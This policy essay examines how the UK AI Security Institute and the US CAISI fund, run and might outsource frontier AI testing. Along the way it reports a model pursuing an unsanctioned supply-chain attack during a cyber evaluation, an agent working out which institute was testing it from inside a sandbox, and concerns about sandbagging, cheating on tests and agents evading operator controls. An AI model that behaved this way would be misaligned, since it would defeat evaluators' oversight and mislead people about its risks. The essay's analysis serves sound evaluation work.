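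Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't want AISI to become a research funder. They consider its technical staff to be its most important asset and would like them to concentrate on work nobody else can do. For large research projects, they suggest a partnership with ARIA, the British agency that funds risky, ambitious research. AISI would help set priorities and lend its expertise.

That arrangement seems sensible, because writing calls for proposals and monitoring grants would take AISI's best people away from testing. But if AISI's staff are always busy with the next model release, ARIA will have to judge proposals without much help.

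### Losing access for 17 days

AISI can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. It has voluntary agreements with the main developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to pass a law before AISI could demand access.

The agreements worked well for a long time. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6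 Astra before release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with allies. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

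In October the White House restored the UK's access to new AI models after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him describing weeks of talks with the American government and developers, some at a gathering the King held in Scotland. Few outside evaluators could rely on a minister and a monarch to help them regain access.

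Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. They seem to be counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's 11 October report of the reversal. Ministers have never confirmed a general loss of access, so nobody outside government can say exactly which models AISI missed or for how long. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by 11 October.

The interruption was short, and it need not have stopped AISI from developing methods, because AISI can experiment on older models and open ones. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. So it could develop many hacking tests on slightly outdated models. It would have more trouble with elicitation techniques that work only on a particular new model, and it couldn't warn anyone about a new model's dangers before release.

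Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, so it would have kept it from a private British evaluator too. Because the restriction depended on nationality, the episode doesn't prove that a state institute is an unreliable supplier. Britain would have been better protected if it had also been paying an American evaluator with access to the model.

The Indian Express quotes Narayan as saying that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

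### New names and new managers

The American institute has better access to American developers but has had less control over its own work. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the institute narrowly escaped major cuts early in President Trump's second term. It became CAISI soon afterwards.

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* explains the change. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The statement gave the centre six duties and required its national-security tests to focus on "demonstrable risks".

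A mandate to focus on demonstrable risks could discourage threat research, because researchers often can't demonstrate a risk until someone has paid them to look for it. Under this mandate, it is easier to justify studying a danger that everyone already recognises than one that may turn out not to exist.

When CAISI became CAISSI in 2026, NIST kept its list of six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name followed a government-wide executive order. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's efforts to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications and digital systems. The latest change of name is therefore weak evidence of what the government wants from its evaluators.

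Changes of management matter more. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job since. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House to work under its science adviser and the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. If so, the National Cyber Director was helping to run the centre when his office asked developers to keep their models from its British counterpart.

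An evaluator whose managers answer directly to the White House will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president or a company he favours. Some people think that being closer to the president could also bring the centre more influence and money, and they may be right.

Congress may give the centre more protection. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. If passed, the bill would make it harder for a future government to abolish the centre, but Congress would still have to vote the money, and the president would still have a lot of influence over who ran it.

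The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal independence either. It describes itself as a directorate of the technology department, so ministers can change its priorities without creating a new body. They did so in 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. So far British ministers have protected the institute and increased its budget, but future ministers might not.

Paying others would still expose the work to politics. IFP would place TELOS inside an existing agency such as NIST, where a new government could cancel its grants or change the subjects it funds. But more would survive a cancelled grant than the closure of a state institute. An evaluator that loses a grant keeps its staff for as long as it can find other money, and anyone can keep using the methods it has published. When a government closes its institute, the staff scatter and may not be free to use what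 they know.

### Public money and private results

A government can pay for an evaluation method and then keep it secret, sometimes for good security reasons. Taxpayers have then funded a method that only the government can use. If the government shares the method with selected allies or developers, it becomes a club good. Taxpayers still benefit somewhat from safer models, but other evaluators have to repeat the work.

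Outsiders may learn little about a publicly run club, as NIST's AI consortium shows. NIST founded it in 2024 so that companies, universities and others could work together on measurement, and it has grown to about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hasn't released records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Without them, it's hard to tell how much the members have learned from each other. In May 2026 NIST gave the group a new name and six subjects, including evaluation science and biological security, and invited more organisations to join.

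The American centre's own reports have also changed. The UK AI Security Institute records that the two bodies published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In 2026 the American centre published its findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. This doesn't prove that the centre is protecting American companies, because it has an explicit duty to assess foreign competitors and their open models are easy to get. But readers who saw only these reports would learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones. Each report could be accurate and the overall picture still misleading, as with the antidepressant trials.

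Parliament can question AISI, but it doesn't always get quick answers. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a response. AISI then offered a date when members would be away. The committee's letter, which UK Parliament published, called this unacceptable conduct for a public institution in all but name. The delay may have been just bad scheduling during a busy summer, but it shows that public ownership alone doesn't guarantee much public oversight.

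A law could require state institutes to publish their methods and results after a fixed delay, unless an independent reviewer agreed that publication would be dangerous. Test items that were still in use could stay private. Neither of the American centre's published lists of duties includes publishing test results, so the centre could stop doing so without obviously neglecting a listed duty.

### More than one supplier

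Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a state institute could become a "single point of failure" if governments cut spending. They propose helping several independent evaluators grow, with money from different sources. They suggest offering direct support, such as quick grants or an agreement to cover an evaluator's legal liability, for two to four years, after which they hope a market will pay for most of the work.

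That timetable is hard to reconcile with the economics. If the market fails because firms can't capture the value of shared methods, it will still fail in four years. Some help can be temporary, such as covering legal risks until the law is clear, but grants for maintaining software and studying new threats will probably have to continue.

Having several suppliers does little to reduce the risk that evaluation work will stop unless they have separate funders. Suppose a single institute does all the work and has a 20 per cent chance of losing its funding and stopping in any year. With three evaluators that each face the same risk but whose funding is unrelated, the chance that all three will stop in the same year is 0.8 per cent. If all three depend on one government grant programme that has a 20 per cent chance of being cancelled, the chance rises back to 20 per cent.

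Britain and the United States could reduce this risk by paying for some of each other's evaluators. Britain already does this on a small scale, as AISI has donated to METR, an American charity that also has many private donors. A British spending cut or a White House order to exclude foreign testers would not necessarily stop METR's work.

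## Can methodology stay public while routine testing is outsourced?

A public institute that stopped testing models and only wrote methods for private firms to apply could gradually lose the ability to write good ones. Testers often discover a method's flaws by using it on a new model. The institute would lose its access to unreleased models, the data from its own tests and the skills its staff keep up through practice. After a few years, its methods might suit only models that are no longer in use.

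Thurnherr and colleagues point out that developing an evaluation is hard to separate from running it and interpreting the results, which supports this objection. Evaluators may want to follow the development of a test they will later run, or at least know who built it and how much access the builders had to a model. An institute therefore has to hand over much more than a set of questions and a marking scheme.

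AISI's accident in July 2026, during what AISI calls a routine cyber evaluation, illustrates what an institute learns by testing. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing about two months after noticing the accident. By then it also had a new evaluation of how often models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. The accident probably helped to prompt this evaluation, because AISI says Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during it. An institute that relied on other people's reports might have waited much longer to learn the same lesson, as the public did with Irregular's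 accidents.

But some of AISI's most useful findings came from experiments that few clients would order. It had to test models with different limits on computing power to show that the limit changes a model's score. It also put an AI agent in a sandbox to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. This work requires regular practice with capable models, including open ones, but the institute doesn't have to test every new release.

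### Which tests to keep

The institute could keep a small share of the tests, chosen for novelty or severity. The UK AI Security Institute did something like this in its first year, when it concentrated on models that seemed likely to match or beat the best available. The institute could also keep tests that draw on information government has and private firms lack, such as those on weapons.

I would also have the institute repeat some of the firms' completed tests, chosen at random. If it repeated 10 per cent of them, a firm that ran 20 tests a year would have an 88 per cent chance of having at least one repeated, but a firm that ran five would have a 41 per cent chance. There are few frontier evaluators and some run few tests, so the institute should probably repeat at least one test from each firm every year.

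The institute would still need the developers' permission to access their models. A developer with a favourable report from a private firm may see less reason to let the institute in. Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and that access has already been interrupted once. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could negotiate model access on behalf of outside evaluators, which would also let officials see the contracts. An institute that did this could ask for its own access in the same negotiation.

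### Handing over a test

Suppose the institute has designed a test of whether AI agents can break into a defended company network, and it wants private firms to run the test on future models. It first has to validate the test by trying it on several models, comparing their results with those of human experts and reading the logs for cheating. A second team, uninvolved in the design, should then try to reproduce the results using only the written instructions. If its scores are much lower, the designers have probably left out something they know from experience. Even if the second team succeeds, that only shows that the method works on the models available at the time, because a later model may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

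The institute then publishes the procedure and software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has become much more willing to do this. techUK (2024) reported in February that AISI would keep its methodologies and detailed results private to prevent manipulation, but it released Inspect within months. AISI still keeps some methods private, but it now invites other organisations to use its Engineering Playbook as a template for "building their own AISI".

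Publishing a method can also spread its mistakes. If firms had copied the test that went wrong in July, including its internet access, all of them might have had accidents or had to stop testing at the same time. The institute would need to number its versions and tell every user quickly when it found a fault. A standard set-up may also be easier for models to recognise. In AISI's sandbox experiment, the agent worked out the institute's name despite the initial countermeasures. A model that recognises a test could hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

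Thurnherr and colleagues warn of a different problem with official guidance. If officials sound too certain about which tests they expect, outside evaluators may stop trying other tests.

Live test items have to stay private even when the procedure is public. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keeping items private is harder when several firms need them. If ten firms have copies and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. The institute could give each firm different items, which would help it trace a leak, but it would have to pay for many more items.

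Alternatively, firms could run the test items without holding a copy. AISI, Anthropic and the privacy-technology organisation OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, for evaluating AI systems. If this works at scale, developers will have less reason to worry about exposing their models, and evaluators about exposing their questions. Someone would still have to run the enclave, and all testing would stop if the enclave failed.

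### Checking the testers

The institute also has to train the firms and check that they can do the work. It could give each firm a reference model, one it has already tested thoroughly, and compare the firm's results with its own. The firm shouldn't know the institute's results beforehand.

A check based on only a few attempts can easily mislead. Mythos Preview first finished AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a competent firm that made ten attempts would still have about a 15 per cent chance of seeing at most one success. The institute would learn more by comparing the number of steps completed than by counting finished runs.

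Adding more tasks helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reference model completes 60 per cent of tasks on average with careful elicitation and 45 per cent with careless elicitation, and the institute passes any firm that gets it to complete at least 50 per cent.

| Number of tasks in the check | Careful firms that fail | Careless firms that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 15% | 31% |
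| 100 | 2% | 18% |

With 100 tasks, the check almost never rejects a careful firm, but it lets through nearly one careless firm in five. To catch more of them, the institute would need a higher pass mark, more tasks or a second check. It could also include a model it had trained to hide a known ability, and see whether the firm noticed. AISI has already run a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

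Reference models go out of date as well. A firm that can test a 2025 model properly may not know how much computing power a 2027 model needs or how that model might cheat.

A firm may also do excellent work on the reference model and then cut corners for clients. If it charges a fixed fee, it saves money by giving the model less time and computing power. The model then scores lower, which may please the developer. I think this is the most dangerous way for outsourcing to fail, because the report can look sound. The institute could set a minimum budget, but would have to keep raising it. It could also require firms to show how the score changed as they gave the model more time and computing power. If the score was still rising when they stopped, readers would know that the model can probably do better. AISI's tool for deciding when to stop a test doesn't remove this risk, because a precise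 estimate of what a model can do on a small budget may still be far below what an attacker could get from it with a large one.

### Getting the data back

If firms run most of the tests, the institute needs their data to learn how well its methods work. The most useful data would include scores on each task, the budget used, any suspected cheating and any faults in the test. The institute could often do without the model's full answers, which developers are more likely to want to keep secret.

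Clients may forbid firms from sending test results to the institute. Clients of ordinary assurance firms already often hesitate to share confidential material with them, and some would worry more if results went on to a government body. The institute could lend its private test items only to firms whose contracts allow them to return the data, perhaps after the model's release. But unless the law required the institute's test, a developer that disliked this condition could hire a firm that used a different test.

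Reporting accidents is easier to justify than reporting ordinary faults. NIST and two other American agencies have issued ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or evaluation. A firm that found a broken answer key would have no reason to report it under these practices, although every other user of the test would want to know.

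Eventually the institute has to retire the test. The firms may object, because they have trained staff to run it and can sell it without further investment, and developers may like a test that their models pass. A contract or regulation that names the test would make it even harder to drop. The institute should therefore say in advance what would trigger retirement, such as models from three different developers all scoring above 95 per cent. It should also run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so that readers can compare scores across the change. If the old test checks for a fixed danger threshold, the scores that trigger its retirement may mean that every leading model now poses the danger.

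### The British roadmap

The UK government's assurance roadmap of September 2025 covers some of what is needed to hand routine testing to private firms, but mostly for the assurance industry as a whole, which is much larger than frontier AI evaluation. It says that the quality of services on the market is unclear and cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

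The government chose to improve quality by starting with individual workers. It promised to convene a consortium, including professional bodies, to lay the foundations for an AI assurance profession. In its first year, the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework for assurance workers, and identify the information that assurance firms need from their clients. Professional certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with AI auditors.

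The government considered two other schemes and decided that the market wasn't ready for them. One was to certify firms' processes, such as a particular way of auditing for bias. This could be slow and expensive, and the roadmap cites a cybersecurity scheme where approval took an average of six months to a year. Firms also often combine processes differently for each client, and a certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. These objections are strong for frontier testing. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to nearly useless in fourteen months, so a similar test might stop being useful soon after it was certified.

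The government could also have accredited whole firms through UKAS, the national accreditation service. It thought this would be difficult because the firms offer varied services and there are few standards to judge them against. For outsourcing routine testing, however, accreditation would be more useful than professional registration, because a registered tester may know exactly how much computing power a model needs but work for a firm that won't pay for it. Checking a firm's work on a reference model would test both its staff and its budget.

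The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI, with a first round due to open in spring 2026. The government justified the fund by saying that market incentives to invest in such innovation were weak, which is close to the economic argument for public funding. The whole fund equals about a sixth of AISI's annual budget. The roadmap calls for spreading knowledge across the industry, but it doesn't require winners to publish their methods. An earlier government competition, which gave more than £500,000 to four teams for new ways to audit AI systems for bias, did make the results public.

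The roadmap describes AISI's work as research on advanced AI and ways to reduce its risks, and stresses that this covers only part of the assurance market. It doesn't put AISI in charge of evaluation methodology. The fund, the consortium and AISI could each develop methods, but nobody has to ensure that those methods are compatible or maintained.

### Inspect as the industry standard

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would give AISI a larger role. They suggest Inspect could become the standard software for public bodies, nonprofits, developers and assurance firms. AISI would also help set requirements for "sovereign assurance", meaning domestic firms that can evaluate models to a high standard for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. UKAS could then certify the firms that met the requirements, giving the government a list of suppliers and helping those firms win private work.

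This proposal fills a gap in the roadmap by giving firms a customer as well as a qualification. It also relies on accreditation, which the government had considered premature fourteen months earlier. AISI's requirements could provide some of the missing standards, at least for a narrow set of tests. But making everyone use Inspect wouldn't make their results comparable, because two firms could run the same task with one allowing the model a hundred times as much computing power as the other.

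The plan would probably do more for testing AI systems in use than for the pre-release tests that AISI is known for. The British government can decide whom it hires to test systems for its own power grid or hospitals, but it can't make an American developer use a British firm before releasing a model unless Parliament passes a law and the developer wants to keep selling in Britain.

Its economic case also needs some caution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the roadmap valued the British assurance industry at nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but the roadmap projected £18.8 billion by 2035. They are more careful about AISI's mandate, acknowledging that anchoring the industry would take the institute beyond its present remit and require a deliberate political decision. They also want it to remain a research hub, so they aren't proposing that it give up testing to write standards.

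### AISI's own plan

On 12 October 2026 AISI announced that it would work with developers and others on best practice. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) presents this as part of a commitment the prime minister made three weeks earlier to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with suitable transparency. AISI argues that models have improved faster than some of the practices for controlling them, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The best practice could later inform formal technical standards, but AISI isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

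The plan is mainly about how developers should build and control their models, not how outside firms should test them. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as technical guidance on gaps that appear during both training and evaluation, so it may still help testers. AISI says the plan draws on three years of testing and research, which is another reason for AISI to keep testing. Developers would probably pay less attention to AISI if it stopped working with their models.

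The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to claiming responsibility for methodology when it describes its own research, saying that its technical teams are building "the infrastructure, tools, and best practices for assessment". That is a fair description of Inspect and the Engineering Playbook, but it covers only what the institute does now. Neither the government's roadmap nor its October plan makes AISI responsible for maintaining shared methods, checking private testers or retiring old tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri's wider mandate is only a proposal.
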